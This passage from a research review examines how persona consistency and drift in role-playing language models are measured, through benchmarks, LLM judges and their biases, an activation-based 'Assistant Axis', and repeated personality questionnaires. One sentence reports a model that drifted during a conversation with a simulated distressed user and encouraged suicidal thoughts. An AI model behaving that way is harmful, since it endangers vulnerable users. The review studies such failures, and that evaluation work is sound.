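| Consistent LLM | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

None of the eight groups of systems matched people on all three dimensions. People led in internal consistency because they answered more questions, but five of the groups had a higher non-contradiction rate. Counting only contradictions would therefore have made most of these systems appear more consistent than people.

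Character.ai led in external consistency because its characters were real public figures. Kim and colleagues chose public figures because they needed people with well-documented lives, and the service doesn't publish its characters' demographic details. A celebrity can mention films, teams and companies that are well covered on the web, while an ordinary person talks about a local shop or a former manager. The system found something to check in 66% of Character.ai's turns but only 51% of people's, although Character.ai also got more of its facts wrong than people did.

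With ten characters per group, the ranking near the top is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues drew new samples from the larger collections, Descriptive Persona's internal consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83, matching Nemotron Personas. The same two groups still ranked lowest.

The human scores show how far below 1 a consistent respondent can fall on this test, since some apparent contradictions will be typing errors, misunderstandings or mistakes by the scoring model. The 63 participants were not a representative sample. Kim and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, most were in their twenties to forties, and Koreans were overrepresented. All of them had to chat in English, which may have led to some contradictions they would not have made in their first language. Scores barely changed as the sample grew from 20 to 63, but this shows only that recruiting more people the same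 way would probably give similar scores.

### Did the training do harm?

Consistent LLM came second to last, even though its developers trained it for consistency. Kim and colleagues conclude that training a model for role-play does not necessarily make it consistent under chained questioning. The results support that conclusion, but they do not show that training is worse than giving a model good instructions, because the groups also differ in their underlying models. Consistent LLM is based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, while the five instructed groups all ran on the newer and much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Those five can therefore be compared fairly with each other, but not with the trained models.

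Twin 2K 500 scored 0.53 for internal consistency and Nemotron Personas 0.81 on the same Gemini model, so the character material and the way a system uses it matter a good deal. Still, the lowest score among the five Gemini groups is well above those of the two trained groups. Kim and colleagues did not interrogate Llama 3.1 8B with the same characters before and after training, so their study can't isolate the effect of training.

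The table shows the share of opening answers that matched later ones, within the same session and in a new one.

| Group | Same session | New session |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron Personas | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 |

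Three of the Gemini groups were more consistent within a session, probably because they could copy their earlier answers. OpenCharacter was 45 points less consistent within a session, which suggests that the interrogation itself disrupted its answers. This is the closest PICON comes to measuring persona drift. But OpenCharacter gave substantive answers to only 11% of the questions, so it may have lost the ability to hold a long conversation, whatever character it was playing. Asking it a few simple questions unrelated to the character after the interrogation would help to distinguish this from persona drift.

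PICON's main scores each cover a whole session, so they don't show how consistency changes during it. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of turns, internal and retest consistency usually declined slightly in longer sessions, while the groups ranked in much the same order. They suggest the decline occurs because the growing history takes up too much of the model's context. Internal consistency may also fall because each new answer has more earlier ones to contradict, as with the line-to-line score.

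### When evasion is the right answer

A character can be evasive because the model is trying to avoid mistakes, because it hasn't understood the question, or because its profile doesn't contain the answer. PICON treats all three alike and counts "I don't know" as evasive. A person with a manager knows the manager's name, but a character described in a few paragraphs has to invent one or decline to answer. For a digital twin, declining may be more accurate. If the real person never mentioned an employer in the survey, a twin that names one has probably made it up, yet it will score better for cooperativeness and, if the company exists, for coverage.

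In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues kept each interrogation to one topic, using one character from each group. The Twin 2K 500 character scored 0.88 for internal consistency on education but 0.11 on its field of work. Kim and colleagues attribute such differences to what its profile covers. The Character.ai character kept answering but contradicted itself more, apparently because it invented details and then forgot them, and its score fell from 0.75 to between 0.49 and 0.60. The two characters' low scores have different causes, so a reader needs the cooperativeness and non-contradiction rates as well as the combined score.

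Evasion can also be part of the character. Kim and colleagues instructed both the characters and the human participants to answer sincerely, which reduces this problem but conflicts with a persona like Ruth's. If GPT-5 tells her to name her last captain, "None of your business" is a good reply for Ruth, but PICON marks it as uncooperative. Suppose she brushes off 40% of the questions and has a non-contradiction rate of 0.95, which gives her the score of 0.74 from the earlier example. If she then drifts into a cheerful assistant's manner and answers 90% of the questions with the same non-contradiction rate, her score rises to 0.92. PICON doesn't measure style, values or personality, so its other scores would not reflect her loss of character.

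## How reliable the judges are

Kim and colleagues' scoring model checks for contradictions between stated facts. Judging Ruth Calder's manner is harder, because the judge must recognize when a line no longer sounds like her. Most role-play studies assume that a language model can do this, and researchers have only recently begun to test the judges themselves.

### Naming the speaker

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition by asking judges who said a line of dialogue, a question with a right answer. The judge reads two lines, the first by a named character and the second by an unnamed one, along with profiles of four candidates. It then gives each candidate a probability of being the second speaker.

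The benchmark has 26,208 items from English novels and 1,658 from Chinese screenplays. Another 699 come from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels, and the judge has to pick the level. For the novels and screenplays, Zhou and colleagues chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right candidate's. They also discarded second lines of fewer than 25 tokens and every item where the model Qwen-max gave the right speaker a probability above 50%. That left 28,565 of more than 110,000 items.

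| Judge | Right speaker ranked first | Right speaker in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 37.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 54.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |

Guessing among four candidates would give 25% and 50%. Twenty students averaged 90.8%, but they each answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Their score shows that readers can find the answers to those questions. It can't be compared directly with Gemini's, which is 22 points lower, because the published comparison has no score for Gemini on the 50 questions or for people on the whole set. Zhou and colleagues expect people to do even better on the whole set, which is plausible but untested.

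The models' scores are also low by design, because the filter removed items that Qwen-max found easy. Some of the published examples are faulty. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. Another marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker, but its explanation supports Tyrion. If such errors are common, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

Training on role-play data did not make models better judges. ByteDance's two Doubao "character" models, which had extra training on role knowledge and identity recognition, did worse than the general models they came from. A model trained on the collection that supplied the novels could not produce usable answers. Reasoning training looks more promising, since QwQ outperformed the equally large Qwen2.5. Taking a majority vote over three or five answers from the same judge made almost no difference. Voting can reduce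 random errors, but it cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

A judge that fails this test may miss some kinds of drift. In one item, Gemini gave Hermione Granger a 75% chance of having spoken a line by Ron Weasley, because the tone seemed too measured for him. If a model playing Ron gradually took on Hermione's measured tone, such a judge might not detect the change. In a scene with several speakers, it might also attribute one character's words to another.

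The failure matters less when the judge already knows who is speaking. A judge of Ruth's lines has her description and only has to decide whether a line fits it, rather than choose between her and three similar people. Characters also tend to drift towards the default assistant, and Ruth resembles the assistant much less than Hermione resembles Ron.

### Judging with the description in hand

The newest models in that test date from mid-2025. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested later models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who built the self-chat benchmark.) The judge reads the persona description, the dialogue so far and one reply, then rates the reply from 1, "clearly inconsistent", to 5, "clearly consistent". A 3 means the evidence is mixed or uncertain.

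The researchers built three test sets from existing collections:

- In the opposite-trait set, a reply that fits a very open-minded person also appears with a description of a very closed-minded one. The judge should rate the first pairing higher.
- In the neighboring-trait set, the wrong pairing involves a different trait. When a friend congratulates a writer on her finished book, the agreeable reply praises the friend's kindness, while the extraverted reply proposes dinner and drinks.
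- In the character set, the judge has a profile such as Pinocchio's and four candidate replies, which it rates one at a time.

The study also introduces a method called PRISM, which replaces the single rating with three multiple-choice questions. They concern what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and its style of language. For each question, option A describes what the persona would do, B is unclear or mixed, and C does not fit the persona. PRISM doesn't use the judge's written answer. It reads the score s that the model assigns to each option (a log-probability) and converts the scores into a probability for A:

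e = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C))

The fidelity score is the average of e over the three questions. Suppose Ruth says, "What a lovely question! Thirty-one years below deck," and the probabilities for A are 0.60 for purpose, 0.05 for her treatment of the other person and 0.10 for style. Her score is 0.25, and the separate values show that the problem is her manner.

The table shows how often each judge scored the right pairing above a wrong one, counting a tie as half. The last column, for the neighboring-trait set, counts only the cases where the right pairing scored above both wrong ones, with no credit for ties.

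| Judge and method | Opposite trait | Neighboring trait | Character | Neighboring trait, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, single rating | 70.9% | 58.3% | 73.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1, PRISM | 93.3% | 75.9% | 89.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, single rating | 85.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 97.6% | 80.9% | 91.1% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single rating | 97.4% | 77.0% | 92.7% | 40.9% |
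| GPT-5.4, single rating | 98.5% | 78.9% | 92.5% | 44.6% |
| People, single rating | 99.6% | 90.5% | 96.9% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.4 almost never misses a reversed trait, so a current judge given Ruth's description should detect a reversal like her change from curt to effusive. A change from curt to reserved would be closer to the neighboring-trait set, where GPT-5.4 still makes many mistakes.

Some of those mistakes are debatable. An agreeable person might well propose dinner, and the pairings count as wrong only because the researchers constructed them that way. The three people who rated 50 groups from each set also had the most trouble with neighboring traits, where their agreement was 0.57 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

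PRISM's large lead in the strict column comes partly from its finer scale, which produces fewer ties. Random scores without ties would put the right pairing first in a third of the groups, so Llama's 3.9% must reflect ties between ratings. The share of ties can be calculated exactly for the opposite-trait set, which has one wrong pairing per group. A tie there adds half a point to the ordinary score and nothing to the strict one. Llama's ordinary score was 70.85% and its strict score 55.20%, so its share of ties was 2 × (70.85 − 55.20), or 31.3%. For GPT-5.4 it was 3%. On the ordinary count for neighboring traits, PRISM with Qwen2.5 leads GPT-5.4 by only about two points.

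Ties matter for drift because a judge that gives a 4 to both a good line and a slightly wrong one will miss the start of a slow decline. PRISM's probabilities can register smaller changes, but the method needs access to a model's internal scores, so Li and colleagues ran it only on open models. Averaging its three questions also isn't always the best measure. On the character set, Mistral, another open model, scored 92% with the style question alone and 87% with all three. These tests cover single replies, so they don't show whether a judge stays equally accurate at round 60.

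### Agreement without accuracy

Researchers often use several judges and treat agreement among them as reassurance. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, let us compare agreement with accuracy. They had pairs of models debate 100 topics, such as whether a cashless society is beneficial. They instructed each debater to be high or low on each of the Big Five traits without mentioning the traits. Judges then read each speaker's side and labeled every trait high or low.

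The table covers the first speaker in debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The first column gives Fleiss' kappa among the judges. The next two give the share of high and low instructions that GPT-4o, as a judge, identified correctly. The last column is the average of those two, which would be 50% by guessing.

| Trait | Agreement among judges | High identified | Low identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
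| Agreeableness | 0.50 | 97.1% | 57.1% | 77.1% |
| Openness | 0.70 | 98.4% | 30.9% | 64.7% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 97.1% | 12.8% | 55.0% |
| Extraversion | 0.12 | 63.1% | 92.2% | 77.7% |
| Neuroticism | 0.48 | 31.4% | 96.6% | 64.0% |

The judges agreed most about openness and least about extraversion. Yet the four judges with published accuracy figures averaged only 62% to 69% accuracy on openness, while three of them averaged 71% to 78% on extraversion. Judges can agree closely because they make the same mistake, such as treating anyone who argues sensibly as open-minded. The kappas may understate agreement because they include a fifth judge, DeepSeek, which gave invalid replies more than 40% of the time.

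GPT-4o rated nearly every speaker high in conscientiousness, including 87% of those instructed to be careless. These ratings may be wrong, or the debaters may have written orderly arguments despite their instructions, which would make "high" accurate. The study can't separate these explanations because it compares the judges' ratings with the instructions and has no human high or low labels for the debates. The judge prompt in the preprint also lists neuroticism twice and omits conscientiousness. If the researchers used it as printed, the results for conscientiousness are hard to interpret.

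Either explanation makes drift harder to measure. Suppose a character's instructions make him careless, but he becomes a diligent assistant over sixty rounds. If the judge rates him as conscientious from the first line, his score can't rise as he changes, so he appears stable. Bhandari and colleagues judged whole debates, so they have no separate early and late scores that could reveal this.

Agreement between a judge and people is better evidence, provided the index can detect disagreement. *PsyMem* (Cheng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes characters with 26 numerical indicators of personality, values, social style and handling of conflict. GPT-4o rates a dialogue on these indicators, and the cosine similarity between its ratings and human ones ranges from 0.96 to 0.98, which looks almost perfect.

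Cosine similarity is a poor choice for this purpose because ratings from 1 to 5 are all positive, which makes any two sets of them look alike. Suppose a person rates four characters 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 4, 3, 4 and 3. They disagree about every character, and the correlation is −1. The cosine similarity is

(3×4 + 4×3 + 3×4 + 4×3) / (√50 × √50) = 48/50 = 0.96

Unrelated ratings would also score highly. If both sets have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the expected score is about 3.5² / (3.5² + 0.8²), or 0.95. The published figures are therefore compatible with good agreement but provide very little evidence for it.

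The fidelity score in the PsyMem study has a similar weakness. The score is 1 − d/4, where d is the typical distance between the judge's ratings and the character's targets, and 4 is the scale's range. If the targets typically lie 0.8 points from the middle of the scale, a judge that gave every character a 3 on everything would produce a score of 1 − 0.8/4, or 80%. The personality scores of the 16 models with full results ran from 76.5% to 81.2%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 79.08%. This narrow range could mean that the models are similar, or that the judge stayed near the middle of the scale.

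### Errors that change with the turn

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to detect drift, but its errors have to stay the same from early turns to late ones. Let p be the true share of out-of-character lines, s the share of them that the judge catches, and f the share of good lines that it wrongly flags. The judge will report

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the judge catches half of the bad lines and flags 10% of the good ones, much like the judge in the lopsided kappa example. If it stays equally strict, a 20-point increase in the share of bad lines raises the share it flags by only 8 points. But if the judge becomes stricter, the flagged share can rise by almost the same amount even when the character hasn't changed.

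| | True share, early | True share, late | Good lines flagged, early | Good lines flagged, late | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character drifts | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 14% to 22% |
| The judge becomes stricter | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 14% to 23% |

Separating the two cases requires another source of evidence. The most direct method is to have people rate a random sample of early and late lines without knowing which are which, and then calculate s and f for each group. The samples need to be fairly large, because with 90 good lines in each group, a difference between 10% and 20% is only about 1.9 times its standard error. A single agreement figure for the whole conversation, such as those Abdulhai and colleagues report, cannot show whether the judge changed.

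Several known biases could make a judge's errors depend on the turn being judged. One is position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a judge compares an early answer with an equally good late one and picks whichever comes first 60% of the time. If the early answer always comes first, the late answers will win only 40% of the comparisons, and the character will seem to have declined. Randomizing the order brings the expected figure back to 50%, which is why Zhou and colleagues shuffle their candidates and Li and colleagues shuffle their answer options. Running each comparison in both orders has the same effect and also shows how often the verdict changes.

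Even when a judge rates lines one at a time rather than in pairs, the turn number could influence its ratings, especially if the rubric mentions drift. Researchers can remove the numbers and present the lines in random order. But removing the surrounding conversation too would hide relevant context, such as a therapist encouraging Henry to open up. Including a fixed number of preceding lines, without turn numbers, gives the judge some context and reveals less about when the line occurred than the full conversation would.

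Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher or lower regardless of quality. Ruth's first reply in the original example has nine words, while the cheerful late one is more than twice as long. A judge biased toward long answers might score the late reply too high and hide part of her drift. But longer replies can contain more evidence about the speaker, so an effect of length isn't always an error.

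The effect of length is hard to isolate in the debate results. Replies averaged 48 words in the debates between the two GPT models and 57 in those between GPT-4o and DeepSeek. As a judge, GPT-4o identified 63.1% of the first speakers told to be extraverted in the debates between the GPT models, but only 7.4% in those with DeepSeek. Length may have contributed, but the speakers were also different models, and Bhandari and colleagues found that DeepSeek followed its instructions less reliably. A better test would have the judge score short and long versions of the same line, with people confirming that both are equally in character.

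Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text from its own model or model family. It may explain why GPT-4 scored better in CharacterEval when GPT-4 was the judge than when the trained scorer was, though the two scorers may also differ in other ways. In a drift study, this bias could hide the decline. As the model drifts from Ruth's character, her lines come to resemble the model's default style, which a judge from the same family may favor.

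Judges from other families can share part of this problem. Li and colleagues warn that judges tend to give high scores to polite, informative replies and miss subtle departures from the persona. Characters often become more polite and helpful as they drift. Using judges from several families is still a useful check. In the coding sessions, for example, Sonnet 5's average gap was positive or negative depending on the judge. When all the judges' scores show the same trend, one family's preferences are unlikely to be the cause, but a preference shared by all the judges could be.

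The wording of the rubric affects some judges much more than others. In the 2026 tests, the researchers added a few lines to the rating prompt that asked the judge to consider purpose, treatment of the other person and style before scoring. Mistral's pairwise score on the character set rose from 81.2% to 86.5%, while Qwen2.5's on the opposite-trait set fell from 85.9% to 82.5%. GPT-5.4's score stayed at 98.5%. Switching from a five-point to a seven-point scale also changed the scores noticeably.

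If the rubric's wording shifts all ratings equally, the trend remains. It may not remain if the wording affects some kinds of lines more than others, since those kinds may be more common late in the conversation. Judges using a rubric that stresses biography would pass most of Ruth's late lines, while judges using one that stresses temperament would fail them. Researchers can score the same early and late lines with two reasonable rubrics and check whether both produce the trend. If only one does, the difference may show which part of the character changed.

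### A measurement from inside the model

None of these biases could affect a score that doesn't depend on reading the text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, obtain one from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and built a separate axis for each:

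1. The model plays 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role has five versions of its instructions and answers the same 240 questions, which gives 1,200 answers.
2. A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, labels how fully each answer adopts the role, and the researchers discard answers that don't adopt it enough.
3. They average the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector, or list of numbers, per role. They do the same for the model answering as its usual self.
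4. They subtract the average vector for the fully adopted roles from the vector for the usual self. The result, a, is the Assistant Axis.

For a later conversation, they average the activations over the tokens of each reply to get a vector hₜ, and calculate how far it lies along the axis:

position at turn t = (hₜ · a) / |a|

A higher value means the model's state is closer to its default assistant. Because the axis is fixed before the conversation starts, the measurement can't become stricter or more lenient at later turns. A judge helped select the answers in step 2, but no judge scores the conversation itself.

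There is good evidence that the axis reflects something about personas. Lu and colleagues found that the main direction in which the role vectors differ closely resembles the axis in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lie towards one end, and roles such as ghost and bard towards the other. Pushing the activations slightly away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, although a judge scored that experiment too.

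In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama moved away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Coding and other practical tasks kept models near their default. A judge's finding that Ruth is turning into a chatbot concerns drift in the opposite direction. The axis would support that finding only if the model playing her started away from the assistant end and moved towards it. The judge and the axis have different sources of error, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two judges.

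A position on the axis can't show whether the model is still playing Ruth, because it is a single number that many characters can share. If the model switched from Ruth to a pirate equally far from the assistant, the measurement would show no drift. A Socratic tutor is already so similar to the assistant that losing the character completely might barely change the position. The same could happen with Ruth because she is an engineer, and "engineer" is one of the roles closest to the assistant end of the axis in Gemma.

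The subject of the conversation may also affect the position on the axis. The main directions that separate the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and the researchers think much of the rest reflects content and sentence structure. Some of that variation could also affect the position, so a move towards the assistant during fifty rounds of pension forms might be partly due to the forms. Running the same conversation without a persona would show how much the subject contributes. These measurements require access to the model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for closed models such as GPT-5.4.

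## Giving a personality questionnaire at intervals

A questionnaire gives trait scores without a judge or access to a model's activations. Researchers can give Ruth Calder the same items before the conversation and again after rounds 20, 40 and 60, each time in a copy of the conversation, and see whether her scores change. In the simplest design, they give the questionnaire only twice. *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), for example, gave models with assigned personalities the 44-item Big Five Inventory before and after a set of dialogues to check whether the personalities had lasted.

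### From ratings to a trait score

1. The researchers choose an inventory. The Big Five Inventory has eight to ten items per trait, so one odd answer has little effect. A shorter form is cheaper to repeat, but with three items per trait, a one-point change in a single rating moves the score by 0.33.
2. They present the items together or one at a time. Frisch and Giulianelli (2024), in *LLM Agents in Interaction*, put all 44 in one prompt and labeled them with letters, so that the model would not confuse an item's number with its rating. Putting each item in its own copy takes 44 calls, but then no answer can influence another.
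3. A program extracts each rating, such as the 1 in "(a) 1". The researchers need a rule for refusals and for answers in prose, and they have to apply it the same way every time. If Ruth starts answering some items with a paragraph and the program drops them, her score can change even though her other ratings have not.
4. The program reverses the items that count against the trait. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reversed score is 6 minus the rating.
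5. It averages the N item scores for the trait: S = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ
6. The researchers repeat the administration several times at this checkpoint, and do the same at later checkpoints with the same items and settings.

The table works through an invented example with four of the inventory's agreeableness items.

| Item | Reversed? | Rating at the start | Score | Rating after 50 rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
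| Is helpful and unselfish with others | No | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Can be cold and aloof | Yes | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Is considerate and kind to almost everyone | No | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Is sometimes rude to others | Yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | | 3.25 | **1.75** | 3.25 | **3.75** |

Ruth's agreeableness rises by two points. If the program had skipped the reversal, her average would have been 3.25 both times, hiding the drift.

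### How large a change has to be

Most changes are smaller than Ruth's, so researchers need to know how much her score varies when nothing has happened. Let s be the standard deviation of the score across repeated administrations at one checkpoint, and n the number of administrations. The average of n scores has a standard error of s/√n. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of

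√(s²/n + s²/n) = s × √(2/n)

At the usual 95% level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. As an illustration, take five administrations per checkpoint and a standard deviation of 0.3:

1.96 × 0.3 × √(2/5) = 0.37

A rise from 1.75 to 2.05 could therefore easily be due to chance. The multiplier of 1.96 is correct only if the researchers already know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from the same ten scores, the correct multiplier is 2.31 and the threshold becomes 0.44.

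| Standard deviation | 5 administrations | 10 administrations | 20 administrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

These values cover the range researchers have found. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reports spreads of about 0.2 for role-played heroes such as Harry Potter, but up to 0.83 for villains such as Adolf Hitler. A single threshold for all characters would produce false alarms for some and miss real changes in others.

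Testing several traits at several checkpoints also raises the risk of a false alarm. Comparing five traits at three later checkpoints with their starting values takes 15 comparisons. If these were independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one would exceed the threshold by accident. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, raises the threshold in the illustration from 0.37 to 0.56.

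The formula accounts only for the variation between repeated administrations of the questionnaire on the same conversation. At temperature zero, five administrations may give identical scores, and any change would then count as drift under the formula. To claim that Ruth drifts in general, researchers need to test several conversations and use the number of conversations as n.

### Two early experiments

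Frisch and Giulianelli tested GPT-3.5 with two opposite personalities. They told "creative" agents to be extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and "analytical" agents to be the reverse. Each agent filled in a personality questionnaire before and after writing a personal story of about 800 words. In a second condition, the agent received a story by an agent of the other type before writing its own.

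The reported trait totals cover different numbers of items, so the table shows each total divided by its number of items, which puts every trait on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait | Analytical, before | After writing alone | After reading a creative agent's story and writing | Creative, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
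| Conscientiousness | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Neuroticism | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Openness | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

The analytical agents' openness rose from 1.5 to 2.2 after they interacted with a creative partner, but it rose even more, to 2.9, when they wrote alone. Frisch and Giulianelli therefore describe these agents as inconsistent rather than as adapting to their partners. Someone who compared only the scores before and after the interaction might have attributed the rise to the creative partner. The agents may have been returning to GPT-3.5's default personality, but the experiment has no group without a persona for comparison.

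The creative agents' scores hardly changed in either condition. Their neuroticism score stayed at about 2.0 even though their instructions called them neurotic, so the score was stable for a trait the model never took on. But their writing changed in a way the questionnaire did not detect. A program that sorted stories by the kinds of words in them identified the writer's personality 98.5% of the time when agents wrote alone, but only 66% of the time after they had read each other's stories, and the creative agents adapted more.

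*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) used longer conversations and more questionnaires. Two copies of a model answered 36 personal questions, such as "What is your most treasured memory?", from a 1997 experiment on how strangers become close. After questions 12, 24 and 36, the model filled in 14 questionnaires with 40 subscales in total. The questionnaires cover the Big Five and other personality traits, relationships, motivation and emotion, and one is about friendship with the conversation partner.

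The researchers repeated each administration ten times and counted the subscales with no statistically significant change across the three checkpoints. These are the counts for the models without a persona:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| Mixtral (8x7B, 8x22B) | 27 | 19 | – |
| Qwen 2 (7B, 72B) | 20 | 16 | – |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had 7 unchanged subscales and GPT-4o had 5. Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more, and that size matters more than model family. The smaller model had more unchanged subscales in all three open families, but the evidence that size matters more than family comes mainly from LLaMA. Among the medium models, the number of unchanged subscales differed by up to 13 between families, while the medium Mixtral model had only 8 fewer than the small one and the medium Qwen model only 4 fewer.

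The small models may also have been stable because they said little about themselves. They often declined to answer, saying they were AIs, or explained a concept such as friendship in general terms, while the larger models invented memories and regrets. Describing a painful childhood would probably change a model's later answers about emotion more than saying it had no childhood.

Counting significant changes is a poor way to compare models because it ignores the size of the change. By the formula above, a model with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as drifting if its score moves by 0.12 points over five administrations, while a model with a standard deviation of 0.3 has to move by 0.37. If the larger models answered more repeatably, they would appear to drift more even if their scores moved by the same amount as the smaller models' scores.

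Some of the changes would also be reasonable. Six of the 40 subscales come from the friendship questionnaire, and a respondent who has exchanged 36 personal answers with someone might well rate that person as a closer friend.

The timing and the prompt also limit the results. The first measurement came after 12 questions, so any change before then was not measured. The models received the conversation as a transcript between "user" and "assistant" and were told their name was "assistant". Their ratings may therefore partly reflect how they read the transcript, which would make them more like observer ratings than self-reports.

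Assigning a persona had mixed effects. GPT-4o had 5 unchanged subscales without a persona, 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented characters, and 6 with emotionally sensitive ones. LLaMA 405B had 7 without a persona, 16 with the outgoing characters, and 10 with the sensitive ones. (The paper's text swaps the two groups in places, so these figures follow its table.) Some of LLaMA's apparent gain in stability could be due to smaller samples, which make changes harder to detect. There were ten conversations for each type of character and 20 without a persona.

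Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, and the first had only one exchange between agents.

### Leaving the questionnaire in the context

Neither experiment tests what happens when a model can see its earlier questionnaire answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied this by asking 120 items one at a time, either with nothing before each item or with all the previous items and answers in the context. Its "conversational history" is the questionnaire itself, and the paper acknowledges that open-ended conversations with people still need testing.

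They gave the questionnaire to seven models three times in each condition and compared the runs with four metrics:

- Total agreement rate is the share of items with the same score in all three runs.
- Distance is the average difference in score per item between two runs.
- Trajectory consistency compares the pattern of scores across the questionnaire. A program smooths each run by averaging over four neighboring items, rescales it to the same average and spread, and fits a curve with a band of uncertainty around it. At each item, it divides the width of the overlap between the three bands by the total width they cover, then averages the result over the questionnaire.
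- OCEAN consistency applies the same method to the five trait scores, placed in all 120 possible orders so that no single order affects the result.

The last two metrics have a serious weakness for research on drift. The program rescales every run, so if all five of a character's traits rise by one point, the rescaled scores are the same as before and the character is rated perfectly consistent. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation has the same weakness.

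The table shows results when the three runs had temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values mean more similar runs.

| Model | Agreement, items alone | Agreement, with history | Trajectory, items alone | Trajectory, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.8% | 71.7% | 38.6 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.8% | 90.0% | 49.2 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 90.0% | 93.3% | 71.6 | 74.9 |
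| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 67.5% | 51.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 24.2% | 30.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.3% | 94.2% | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45.8% | 57.5% | 36.2 | 45.1 |

Conversation history made five of the seven models more consistent when Sandhan and colleagues varied the temperature, and it usually did the same when they varied the wording of the test. They explain this as in-context learning, in which a model treats its earlier answers as examples to follow.

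Sandhan and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing every earlier answer with "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", an option the models normally chose two or three times in 120 items. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for every item. For the latter two models, high consistency when earlier answers are visible may be almost no evidence of personality. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models also draw on a personality of their own, but those models may just be less likely to copy a repeated answer.

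Conversation history also changed the trait scores, most of all in the two GPT models. A researcher who asks the items separately at the start but in a single session later could mistake the resulting difference for drift.

Keeping the history mainly made the ratings more repeatable. For 32 fictional characters played by the GPT models, it raised the share of identical ratings from about 35% to 51% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% with GPT-4 Turbo. Sandhan and colleagues report that the scores also fit human ratings of the characters slightly better. Their alignment score rose from 67.9 to 68.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while answers chosen at random scored 67.4.

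### An interview instead of a form

A character may also refuse to fill in a form, or may choose options that don't fit the way it talks. *InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023, a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built RoleBench) therefore replaced the form with an interview. For example, it turned "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences" into a question and let the character answer in its own words. It asked each question in a separate context.

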